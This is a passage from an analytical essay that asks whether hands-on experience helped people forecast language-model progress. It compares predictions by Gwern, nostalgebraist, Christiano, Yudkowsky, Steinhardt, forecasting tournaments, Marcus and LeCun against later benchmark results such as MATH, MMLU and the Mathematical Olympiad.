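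He noted that GPT-3 with a few examples did about as well on most tasks as a fine-tuned version of BERT-Large, a Google model about 500 times smaller. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, GPT-3 averaged 72 and BERT-Large 69. He thought either GPT-3 could do far more than the prompts had revealed, or making the model 500 times larger had achieved very little.

The first explanation was closer to the truth, at least for reading comprehension. In 2021, Microsoft and Nvidia trained a model with 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, and it scored only about 48% on the high-school part of RACE, as nostalgebraist's flat curve would suggest. But in 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 82%. Though Chinchilla was less than half the size of GPT-3, DeepMind had trained it on more than four times as much text and used a different prompt format. Nobody can tell from these scores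 how much each change contributed. Nostalgebraist was right that adding parameters would not be enough, but wrong that the gap with fine-tuned models was unlikely to close.

His prediction about usefulness was less accurate. He wrote in 2020 that people would always prefer fine-tuning as a practical tool, but today most people use language models by typing instructions, and very few prepare a dataset first. He was partly right, because developers now do a lot of fine-tuning before release to make models follow instructions well. His experience had taught him to spend a few days preparing data for each new task, which was right for the models he had worked with but misled him about the ones that came next.

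The 2021 draft also predicted that larger models would automate routine language work but would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. Later models were far better at mathematics and programming than GPT-3, which would have badly surprised anyone who relied on this forecast. But developers trained these models in new ways as well as making them larger, so their success doesn't show that size alone was enough.

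Gwern predicted the technology more accurately than he predicted people's reactions to it. He expected the scaling trend to continue and more abilities to appear, and both happened. But in 2020 he also thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach, let alone start an arms race. By the time he wrote *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), several had built their own versions of GPT-3, and Google Brain and DeepMind were making scaling a priority.

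In the 2022 review, Gwern predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, and its competitors hurried to follow. He added a note calling the prediction his most important wrong one. Some other forecasts on the same list were good, such as rapid progress in generating video, but others had not come true several years later, such as his expectation that images designed to fool the largest vision models would stop working. He chose and graded these predictions himself, although his notes record several failures.

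On balance, Gwern read the GPT-3 results better than nostalgebraist did. Hands-on experience doesn't explain why, because both had it and nostalgebraist's was probably closer to ordinary professional practice. They seem to have differed more in their questions, since nostalgebraist compared GPT-3 with the best tool available in 2020 while Gwern asked what would happen if the trend continued.

### Whose view did GPT-3 fit?

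In 2021, Yudkowsky had a similar argument with Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making language models do what people want. They debated how suddenly AI would transform the world (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano expected slightly weaker systems to have large effects before very powerful ones arrived. Yudkowsky thought the most important changes could come abruptly, even if some underlying measure improved smoothly. He called GPT-3's generality "weirdly shallow", saying it could handle more kinds of text problem than a chimpanzee but was less deeply intelligent.

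In the comments, Christiano objected to Yudkowsky's remark about people "caught flatfooted" by GPT-3 and other advances, saying that GPT-3 was "much (much) closer" to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky answered that being unsurprised in retrospect wasn't enough, because once people know the outcome, somebody can always find a graph on which it lies along a straight line.

Yudkowsky was right about this, and it applies to both him and Christiano, since neither pointed to a dated forecast of GPT-3. Christiano also worked at OpenAI while the company was building GPT-3, and Brown and colleagues thanked him for early discussions of how language models scale. He may well have expected something like GPT-3, but if he did, we can't tell how much of that came from his general understanding of neural networks and how much from what he learned from colleagues.

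Christiano wanted a fair comparison, so he offered to bet on almost any question about AI. He suggested finding a batch of events to which Yudkowsky gave a 20% chance and Christiano gave 5%. The two eventually agreed to record forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad. During that discussion, Christiano said that his calm about GPT-3 came from a general sense of which developments would be surprising. Practitioners ask others to trust a similar intuition, but Christiano was unusual in being willing to turn his into probabilities.

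### Could a smooth curve have predicted few-shot learning?

Matthew Barnett, another commenter on the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, supported Christiano with a graph of how well successive language models had predicted the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend by only a year or two of normal progress, so Barnett thought someone who extended the trend line in 2018 would have been only mildly surprised.

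Gwern replied that this measured the wrong thing, because nobody could have told from that line at what loss a model would start learning from examples in its prompt, write useful programs or support a profitable business. He challenged Barnett to find anyone who had predicted in 2018 both what a model of GPT-2's size would do and that few-shot learning would appear at roughly ten times that size. Barnett said he could not, but argued that this was much more specific than asking whether models would reach GPT-3's score. He also pointed to a Google chatbot whose ratings for sensible and specific replies had improved steadily as its loss fell.

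We can test Gwern's objection against the arithmetic results. According to Kaplan and colleagues' formula, increasing a model from 1.3 billion to 13 billion parameters should lower its loss by about 16%, and increasing it from 13 billion to 175 billion should lower it by about 18%. Although these reductions are nearly equal, the first increase in size raised the score on three-digit addition from under 1% to 8%, and the second raised it from 8% to 80%. Nothing in the loss curve shows that the second increase would matter more. Vaniver, another commenter, made the general point that people were drawing "straight lines in the wrong variables".

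Someone, apparently Christiano, replied that Gwern was attacking a straw man. He argued that people who build these models look at loss but also extrapolate scores on the tasks they care about, and that the real surprise of GPT-3 was that trends continued when pessimists had expected them to break. In a separate reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano said he was happy to make predictions about benchmarks, revenue or anything else they could measure.

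Extrapolation works fairly well for averages. The combined score on Brown and colleagues' 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size, so somebody could have extended the curve. It works much less well for single tasks. nostalgebraist did what the reply recommended when he extrapolated the reading-comprehension curves, and he reached the wrong conclusion. For three-digit addition, a forecaster with results from models up to the size of GPT-2 would have seen only scores below 1% and had no reason to expect GPT-3's 80%.

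Somebody who had tested the model with 13 billion parameters would have known that it could already do two-digit addition about half the time, and that a much larger model would probably do it reliably. But those results were not public, so an OpenAI researcher could have made a better forecast than an equally capable outsider without having better intuition.

Edouard Harris, a commenter in the same thread, took the lack of forecasts as evidence that people probably couldn't predict a model's abilities from its size. Harris reasoned that such predictions would be extremely valuable, so somebody probably would have made them if they could. Harris allowed for one exception, OpenAI's decision to build GPT-3, which was itself a bet that greater size would bring greater abilities. That seems right, but the bet could have paid off with many different abilities, so we can't tell from it whether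 anyone at OpenAI expected the ones that appeared.

Christiano's offer to predict revenue led to one forecast about a descendant of GPT-3, Codex, which OpenAI had trained to write computer code and had recently released. During the debate, he tentatively suggested that Codex's revenue would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he could not claim to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved massively within two years and programmers adopted it widely.

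Under Christiano's forecast, revenue would have been below about $80 million a year by 2024. In July 2024, Microsoft's chief executive said that GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant first built on Codex, was already a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. GitHub's revenue at that time was reportedly at least $200 million a year. Christiano was right about the direction, but his estimate of the amount was much too low. Yudkowsky's range was wide enough to include almost any outcome.

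## Forecasts of mathematics and knowledge benchmarks, 2021 to 2025

In 2021, forecasters began to predict what scores language models would reach on specific benchmarks by specific dates. These forecasts are better evidence of whether experience helped than the arguments about GPT-3, because practitioners, superforecasters and online crowds answered similar questions and anyone can compare their answers with the results. Most of the forecasts concern two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. Dan Hendrycks led the work on both while he was a graduate student of Jacob Steinhardt's at the University of California, Berkeley.

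### What the creators of MATH expected

MATH consists of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. A model has to write its own answer, such as a fraction, and a program checks it. For *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculators. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. The best language model solved 6.9% of the test problems.

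Hendrycks and his co-authors, who were practitioners at a university, expected larger models to help very little. They had trained four sizes of GPT-2 on mathematics. The smallest, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4%, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.9%. GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than that, but without the mathematical training it scored 5.2%. They calculated that if the trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%.

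This figure can be reproduced from the GPT-2 scores, which rose by about 1.3 points for every tenfold increase in model size. At that rate, another 33 points would take about 26 tenfold increases. The researchers concluded that large gains would require new algorithms.

One of their own experiments suggested that scores could improve without a much larger model. Extra training on a large collection of exercises and worked solutions let the smallest GPT-2 match a model about 130 times its size without this training. Another experiment was misleading. When they made the largest GPT-2 write out a solution before giving its answer, its score fell to 5.3%, and they suspected that early mistakes were derailing the rest of the solution. They added that writing out solutions might help once models made fewer mistakes.

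MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) explains that students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the psychology licensing exam. Random guessing would score 25%. According to Planned Obsolescence, GPT-3 scored 44% when the benchmark came out, and expert level is about 90%.

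### The 2021 contest

In August 2021, Steinhardt commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. The contestants were mostly generalists, so they count as outsiders here. They predicted the best published score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave a probability distribution for each score, so Steinhardt could check their confidence as well as their central estimates.

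Besides MATH and MMLU, he chose two vision benchmarks. One measures how well a model recognises actions in short videos, and the other how well it classifies small images after someone has subtly altered them to fool it. These were the forecasts for June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.6% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

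The results on MATH and MMLU were both outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. DeepMind's Chinchilla had set the MMLU record in March 2022. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Chinchilla's score was already higher than the 63.4% the forecasters expected for June 2023.

Progress on the altered images was slower than the forecasters expected, so they had not underestimated AI in every area. Forecasters on other platforms hadn't either. A review published by Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded Steinhardt's contest, cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. The analysis found weak and inconclusive signs that users had expected faster progress than occurred.

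The Hypermind contestants may not have tried very hard. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for all four years, shared by 60 to 70 people, so the average payment for one year's forecast was about $20. The website also limited how wide a distribution contestants could enter.

But careful forecasters without these excuses also missed the jump on MATH. Eli Lifland, who ranked near the top of several forecasting platforms, badly underestimated both MATH and MMLU. He said afterwards that even if the website had let him enter any distribution, 50% would very probably have been above his 95th percentile for MATH. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI. Samotsvety could use any distribution, and it gave roughly a one in four chance that the best score would be above 50% in 2026. Models reached that level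 in 2022. Lifland belonged to Samotsvety, so these two misses aren't entirely independent.

Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the contestants. When their forecasts came in, he wrote that he was surprised to see 52% on MATH for 2025 and wasn't sure his own range would have included 50%. He had helped create the benchmark and his students had trained models on it, so few practitioners could have known it better. The outside forecasters were still closer to the actual result. This is fairly strong evidence against the value of experience, although it involves only one practitioner, who didn't write down a number.

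He argued that the median machine-learning researcher would have done even worse, because he usually expected faster progress than his colleagues did. Some of his students thought this difference was large. At least one person had told his group that MATH was a pointless benchmark because it was far beyond what models could do.

This evidence is very thin, as it consists of Steinhardt's impression of his colleagues and an anecdote. He suggested that researchers who wanted to defend their reputation should register forecasts for the following year. The argument also concerns typical researchers, many of whom had never trained a large language model. Google's researchers were better placed to predict the jump, but none of them seems to have published a forecast.

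### How Minerva reached 50%

The jump on MATH came from a Google model called Minerva. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) took Google's existing general language model, PaLM, in three sizes and trained it further on about 38.5 billion tokens of web pages and scientific papers containing mathematics. They took care to keep the formulas intact, unlike in many earlier collections of web text.

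Minerva's developers also put four solved problems in the prompt, which led the model to write out its reasoning step by step before answering. They had the largest version write 64 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer.

This last technique, majority voting, works because a model's wrong answers are usually spread over many possibilities. If a model answers a problem correctly on 40% of its attempts and gives no particular wrong answer on more than 10%, a single attempt will probably fail, but the right answer will almost certainly be the most common among 64 attempts.

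These are the scores on MATH, by number of parameters:

| Model | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| Minerva, one solution | 14.1% | 27.6% | 33.6% |
| Minerva, majority voting | 25.4% | 43.4% | 50.3% |

Increasing PaLM's size from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters added only 4 points. For the largest model, the mathematical training added about 25 points and voting another 17. The smallest Minerva, with one solution per problem, did better than a PaLM more than 60 times its size. The table doesn't isolate the effect of writing solutions step by step, but writing them that way had raised PaLM's score by about 40 points on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems.

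Memorised answers don't seem to explain the result. Lewkowycz and colleagues took the 100 correctly solved problems on which the 62-billion-parameter version was most confident, searched for them in the web pages used for training, and found none. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems the model had solved, and saw no clear drop in accuracy.

Hendrycks and his co-authors were therefore right that size alone would achieve little. PaLM was three times as large as GPT-3 and still scored below 9%. They were also right that progress would need better methods, but these were quite simple and arrived within about a year. They had even tried two of them, mathematical training and written-out solutions. But they had tested written-out solutions on a model too weak to benefit, so that experience would have been a poor guide to what a much larger model could do.

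Extrapolating from early scores failed for a similar reason. The trend in those scores showed the effect of changing only a model's size, but contestants had to forecast the best score anyone could get by any permitted method. Researchers published the main work on step-by-step prompting and majority voting in early 2022, months after the contestants had entered their forecasts. In 2021, even someone who knew a lot about language models could hardly have named the methods that would work, but a forecaster could still have allowed more for methods that nobody had thought of yet.

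The published record also understated what existing models could do, because few people had tried hard to improve on it. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested an OpenAI model that was already publicly available, and it scored 19.1%. So even without Minerva, an ordinary model could have beaten the contestants' central forecast if somebody had tested it and published the score.

Lifland explained his own mistake similarly. In his *Personal forecasting retrospective*, he wrote that he had underestimated how many easy improvements people would find as interest in language models surged after GPT-3. He also thought he had paid too little attention to how quickly scores tend to rise on new language benchmarks. For example, models had passed human performance on SuperGLUE in about a year and a half. AI researcher Owain Evans gave the example of LAMBADA, where the best score rose from 7% to 49% within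 a year.

Evans admitted he was speaking with hindsight, but he thought even a score of 80% on MATH should have had more than a 5% chance. An outsider with no feel for neural networks could have made this argument in 2021 by looking up the history of other benchmarks.

### The rematch

Steinhardt took up his own challenge in July 2022. He and his research group spent an hour discussing what the best scores on MATH and MMLU would be at the end of June 2023, and he published the forecasts with his reasoning in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*.

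For MATH, he started with the trend since the benchmark came out. The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month, which would take it to 85% by the deadline. But scores on other benchmarks had usually risen quickly at first and then slowed, so he guessed that progress would be 60% as fast as before, which gave 71%.

He also listed ways to improve on Minerva and estimated how many points each might add. If a large organisation made a serious attempt, he expected a gain of about 21 points, which again gave a forecast of 71%. After looking at the Metaculus forecast of 74%, he raised his median to 73%.

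For MMLU, he noticed that Minerva was much better than Chinchilla at the science and mathematics questions, which made up a third of the subjects. Combining the best of both would already give about 74%. He allowed for some general progress and settled on a median of 82%. Hypermind's medians at the time were much lower, at 64% for MATH and 72.5% for MMLU.

The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. They fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's distributions, so he did well on both. His MATH forecast would have been slightly closer if he hadn't adjusted it towards Metaculus.

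Because he had published his reasoning, he could also check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He compared the gains he had expected on MATH, in percentage points, with his best guess about where they had come from:

| Source of improvement | Expected in 2022 | Estimated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A better method than voting for choosing an answer | 8, possibly up to 25 | 0 |
| More training on mathematics | About 5 | −1 |
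| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly up to 10 | 8 |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 4, if anyone paid for it | 4 |
| A larger model | About 2, if anyone built one | 5 |
| More general training data | Not considered | 2 |

Steinhardt thought his reasoning had been good but not great. He had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data, and that a new model could be worse than Minerva in some ways, such as being trained less on mathematics. The zero for choosing an answer is partly a technicality, because OpenAI's researchers did find a better method than voting. It added about 10 points but relied on training data that the contest rules excluded.

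The estimates for 2023 are rough guesses, because OpenAI had not said how large GPT-4 was or what it was trained on. They add up to 18 points, while the record rose by 19.3. The table is therefore reasonable evidence that Steinhardt knew which kinds of improvement to expect, but not that he could measure them. His detailed list and his adjusted trend line both gave a central forecast of 71% for MATH, so an outsider who knew that progress on benchmarks tends to slow down could have reached the same number without knowing how any of the improvements worked.

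After the results came in, Steinhardt judged the Metaculus crowd about equal to himself, perhaps slightly better. He ranked the AI experts in the XPT, the 2022 tournament in which domain experts competed with superforecasters, below both. He ranked the XPT superforecasters lower still, and Hypermind last.

This ranking reversed his impression from the year before that experts were worse than generalists. He suggested two explanations. Experts who register forecasts may be better than those who don't. Also, the poor predictions he had in mind from 2021 came from casual hallway conversations, while the new ones were formal and had some money attached. If he is right, we shouldn't take practitioners' offhand remarks as a fair sample of what they could predict if they tried.

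However, the ranking rests on only two benchmarks, and Steinhardt was grading his own forecasts. The XPT had no question about 2023, so he had to judge its forecasts for 2024 by comparing them with newer Metaculus forecasts, which were made with another year's news. Hypermind came last only because of its MMLU forecast, and he thought its MATH forecast was better than his own. The tie at the top also fits poorly with the view that experience matters, because anyone could join the Metaculus crowd.

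The crowd's longer-range forecasts were also good. In July 2022, Metaculus users expected a score of 88% on MATH in 2025, whereas the original Hypermind contestants had expected 52%. By early 2025, the best models scored about 97% on a 500-problem sample of the benchmark, and forecasters had moved on to harder tests such as FrontierMath.

### Experts against superforecasters

The XPT is the largest direct comparison between experts and generalists from this period. From June to October 2022, its 169 participants forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

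The tournament's "domain experts" were experts in various fields relevant to existential risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks*. The organisers classed 32 of them as AI experts. Some were well-published researchers from companies and universities, but the organisers did not require anyone to have trained a neural network. About 42% of all the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People in that movement often worry about advanced AI, so many of the experts may have expected rapid progress for reasons other than technical experience.

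By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the organisers published the scores in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
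| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about passages several thousand words long. On all four forecasting questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four outcomes resulted from rapid progress in language models, so the evidence is probably much closer to 3 to 1. Even the experts thought each outcome was less likely than not.

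Some of the experts' advantage may have come from following the news. Minerva appeared close to the deadline for the tournament's first-stage forecasts. It had already scored 50.3% on MATH, while the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 in that stage was 55%. Steinhardt thought the superforecasters had missed the Minerva paper, and that the experts might have done better simply because they had seen it. By the final stage, at least one participant was citing the Hypermind results as a warning against underestimating progress, and the superforecasters had raised their forecasts a lot, though they still expected lower scores than the experts did.

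(At least one participant already knew GPT-4's score on MMLU, months before the public, and sat that question out.)

The experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7%, but their 95th percentile was 95% and his was 97.5%. In August 2023, Metaculus gave a 15% chance that the score would exceed the experts' 95th percentile and a 7% chance that it would exceed his. He attributed the difference to his practice at forecasting, because novices tend to make their ranges too narrow. Knowing about AI seems to have helped with the central estimate, but the width of the range depended on forecasting skill, which people can learn without training any models.

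Across all 38 questions, the experts had no clear advantage. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's.

Another possible explanation for the experts' success on AI is that experts are simply more optimistic about technology than superforecasters. On two climate questions, the domain experts also expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did, but there their optimism made their forecasts less accurate. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the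 air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The machines removed 0.01 million.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants' forecasts with those of two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either algorithm. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still did not beat trend extrapolation.

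This result reflects less badly on experts and superforecasters than it seems to, because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple algorithms do well on both. The comparison pools all 38 questions, so it doesn't show how well extrapolation did on AI. Assuming no change would have done very badly on MATH, where the record rose by 19 points in the year after the tournament opened.

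### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual high-school contest with six problems that require full proofs. A gold medal usually takes about five correct solutions. The XPT's experts and superforecasters both thought an AI was very unlikely to reach this standard by 2025. So did Paul Christiano, who had discussed the question with Eliezer Yudkowsky in their November 2021 debate.

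The discussion began when somebody mentioned that Metaculus gave about an 8% chance of an AI winning gold by 2025. Yudkowsky said his own probability was at least 16%. He hadn't studied the question in depth, and later said he had doubled a Metaculus forecast that seemed absurd to him.

Christiano at first put the probability of an AI winning an Olympiad gold medal below 4%. Then he looked through ten years of Olympiad papers and imagined how a very impressive theorem-proving program would do on each. He thought gold was possible in two of the years, tough but possible in four, and unlikely in the other four. Gold looked easier than he had expected, so he raised his probability to 8%. He also gave a 4% probability to an AI solving the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025.

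Christiano restated both numbers in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in early 2022, and said he would treat Yudkowsky's "at least 16%" as exactly 16%. Some people were unsure whether the deadline was the 2025 Olympiad or the end of that year. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, Christiano explained that he had meant an AI built before the contest.

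In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model worked under the same rules as the students, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind also reached gold level. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet.

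Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability Christiano had, so by Christiano's rule he earned one bit of credit, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit. Neither really predicted the outcome, since Yudkowsky also thought it unlikely.

Christiano's other forecast held up better. He was right that an AI could win gold well before it could solve the hardest problems, though the delay was short. His rule for choosing the hardest problem usually picked problem 6, and according to *Hurtling through 2026*, none of the models that won gold in 2025 solved it. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved problem 6 and finished one point short of gold. His rule picked problem 3 that year, because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, and the systems did not solve problem 3. In July 2026, several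 AI systems got a perfect score.

This bet does not support the idea that experience helps. Yudkowsky was closer, although Christiano had led work on language models at OpenAI and Yudkowsky did not train models. But Christiano's experience was not especially relevant. He called the bet a test of "a particular intuition I have about a field I haven't ever worked in", and said there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He and several people who commented on the bet were thinking about programs built for proving theorems, but Wei said that OpenAI had reached gold without a narrow method designed for the task.

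The AI experts in the XPT put the probability of gold at 8.6%, about the same as Christiano did, although they had almost another year of information and most of them would have known about Minerva. After seeing Minerva's result, Lifland moved his median date for an Olympiad gold from 2047 to 2033, which was still eight years too late.

Some practitioners may have had a better sense of what was coming. One commenter on Christiano's post predicted that Yudkowsky would win and claimed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability even higher than 16%. Christiano replied that most academics in AI would probably be on his side. Another commenter gave 30% and, when asked why, cited only an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. Practitioners ask others to trust this sort of hunch, and here it was closer to the truth than any of the carefully reasoned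 forecasts. But nobody collected forecasts from people who trained large models, so we don't know how many of them shared it.

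## Claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, and what researchers believed

While forecasters were underestimating how well language models would do on MATH and MMLU, some critics argued that deep learning was close to its limits. Gary Marcus made the best-known version of this argument in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022, three months before Minerva. Marcus is a cognitive scientist whose doctoral work disputed a neural-network account of how children learn verbs, and he founded a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. He knew the field far better than most outsiders, but he had not made his career by training networks.

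Marcus argued that deep learning recognises patterns, so it works best when a new case resembles the training examples and mistakes do little harm, as in tagging holiday photos. He thought trustworthy AI would also need symbol manipulation, in which a program applies exact rules to codes that stand for things. For example, a spreadsheet can add two numbers it has never added before because its rule for addition doesn't depend on past examples. Marcus wanted hybrid systems that combined the two.

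### How Marcus's claims turned out

Several of the claims can't be tested. Marcus wrote that falling loss did not measure "genuine comprehension", but he named no task or score that would. He also wrote that scaling laws might not hold forever and that deep learning was perhaps already approaching diminishing returns, but he gave no date or amount. In his 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, he had already written that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", as he had anticipated in 2012. Because he wrote "may" and gave no date, no result could prove him wrong. Still, someone who took the warning seriously in 2018 would have been poorly prepared for GPT-3.

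Marcus was right about radiology, and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent deep learning, was wrong. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years. Marcus pointed out in 2022 that no radiologist had lost their job to it. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Few people had more experience with neural networks than Hinton, but he learned little from that experience about the rest of a radiologist's work or how hospitals adopt technology.

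Marcus's most important testable claim was that scaling had started to falter on reasoning, common sense and truthfulness. He relied partly on DeepMind's results for Gopher, a model larger than GPT-3. He turned out to be most wrong about reasoning. Within a month of his essay, Google published PaLM, which solved 58% of the word problems in GSM8K when prompted to reason step by step, and followed it with Minerva in June. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, GPT-3 had scored 79%, and GPT-4 scored 95% a year after the essay.

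But Marcus's narrower point, that size alone did little for some abilities, was partly correct. PaLM was very large and still did badly on MATH until Google gave it more mathematical training and better prompts. Similarly, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at avoiding common misconceptions after its initial training, and improved greatly after further training on human feedback. A reader who concluded from Marcus that deep learning would not fix these weaknesses soon would still have predicted badly.

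His claim that GPT-3 could not integrate information from basic web searches was already out of date. In December 2021, OpenAI had described WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to search the web and cite its sources. Human judges preferred its answers 56% of the time to those written by the people who had demonstrated the task.

Arithmetic took longer to improve. Marcus wrote that deep learning on its own still struggled with it, and this stayed true for at least another year. When Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, it multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. By July 2025, OpenAI's experimental model was writing math Olympiad proofs without a calculator or any other tool.

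Marcus also gave the example of NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map each time. In a 2021 competition, the best program built from hand-written rules scored about three times as high as the best deep-learning entry. This example held up well. When Davide Paglieri and colleagues tested language models on NetHack in late 2024, the best one got about 1.5% of the way through the game on average.

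He made only a conditional claim about self-driving cars, that if scaling did not produce safe ones, the industry would have wasted tens of billions of dollars. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that its driverless cars had covered 56.7 million miles with 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. This doesn't settle whether scaling produced safe cars, because Waymo also relies on detailed maps, laser sensors and a lot of conventional engineering.

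The prediction about hybrids is the hardest to judge. Marcus counted AlphaGo as a hybrid because it combined neural networks with a search method from the 1950s. Under a definition that broad, a chatbot that writes and runs a short program to check its arithmetic is also a hybrid. Marcus argued in 2025 that such tools, which developers use widely, had vindicated him. However, he had expected researchers to need symbols for reasoning itself, and the 2025 Olympiad results are evidence against that.

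### His replies

Marcus later described the essay as narrower than its title, telling Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person in all areas. In a later post, he argued that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had treated scaling as the way to reach AGI, had ridiculed Marcus for doubting it, and was now moving towards Marcus's view. A reader objected that GPT-4 had appeared a year after the essay and was a significant advance on GPT-3.

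The reply is fair to the essay's main thesis, which was about trustworthy, general AI. It doesn't cover the passages on reasoning and common sense, where Marcus described limits that researchers were already running into. Readers of those passages in 2022 would naturally have expected the next few models to disappoint, but the models didn't.

To his credit, Marcus also made testable predictions. In December 2022, three months before GPT-4's release, he published seven about it. He was right that it would still make foolish errors and state falsehoods fluently, but wrong that developers would be unable to connect its output reliably to other programs. Doing so soon became routine. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about ten difficult tasks, such as writing Oscar-calibre screenplays. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of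 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds, the bet made sense for Brundage only if he thought his chance of winning was above 91%.

### A sceptic who had trained networks for decades

Yann LeCun was also sceptical, despite decades of experience with neural networks. In the late 1980s he built networks that read handwritten digits, and he later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. By 2022 he was chief AI scientist at Meta.

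On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, LeCun described an object on a table. If somebody pushes the table, the object moves with it. He believed that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, even one as powerful as "GPT-5000".

This was a bold and specific prediction, and it failed within about a year. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on text and computer code, and GPT-4 could both correctly answer that the object would move with the table. LeCun may have been right that hardly anyone writes this fact down, but he wrongly assumed that a model could learn only what some passage states. People write constantly about trays, lorries and things falling off them, and a model can combine these indirect clues.

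LeCun returned to Fridman's podcast in March 2024 with a broader argument. He said developers can train a model to handle the questions most people ask, but it will always fail on many unusual ones because there are so many of them. He also estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, 50 times the roughly 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text used to train a large language model. He concluded that text could not supply most of what people know about the physical world.

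The first part of this defence is hard to refute, because developers might have prepared the model for any question it answers correctly. The comparison of data is more interesting, but much of what reaches the eye is repetitive, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much anyone can learn from it. Neither argument supports the original prediction that the information was missing from text.

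Hinton told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that deep learning would be able to do everything. LeCun had worked on neural networks for about as long as Hinton and had spent a year in his research group in the 1980s. But they disagreed about language models, much as Gwern and nostalgebraist had disagreed about GPT-3. Hinton and LeCun also both made confident forecasts that turned out to be wrong, one too optimistic and the other too pessimistic.

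### A bet about pictures

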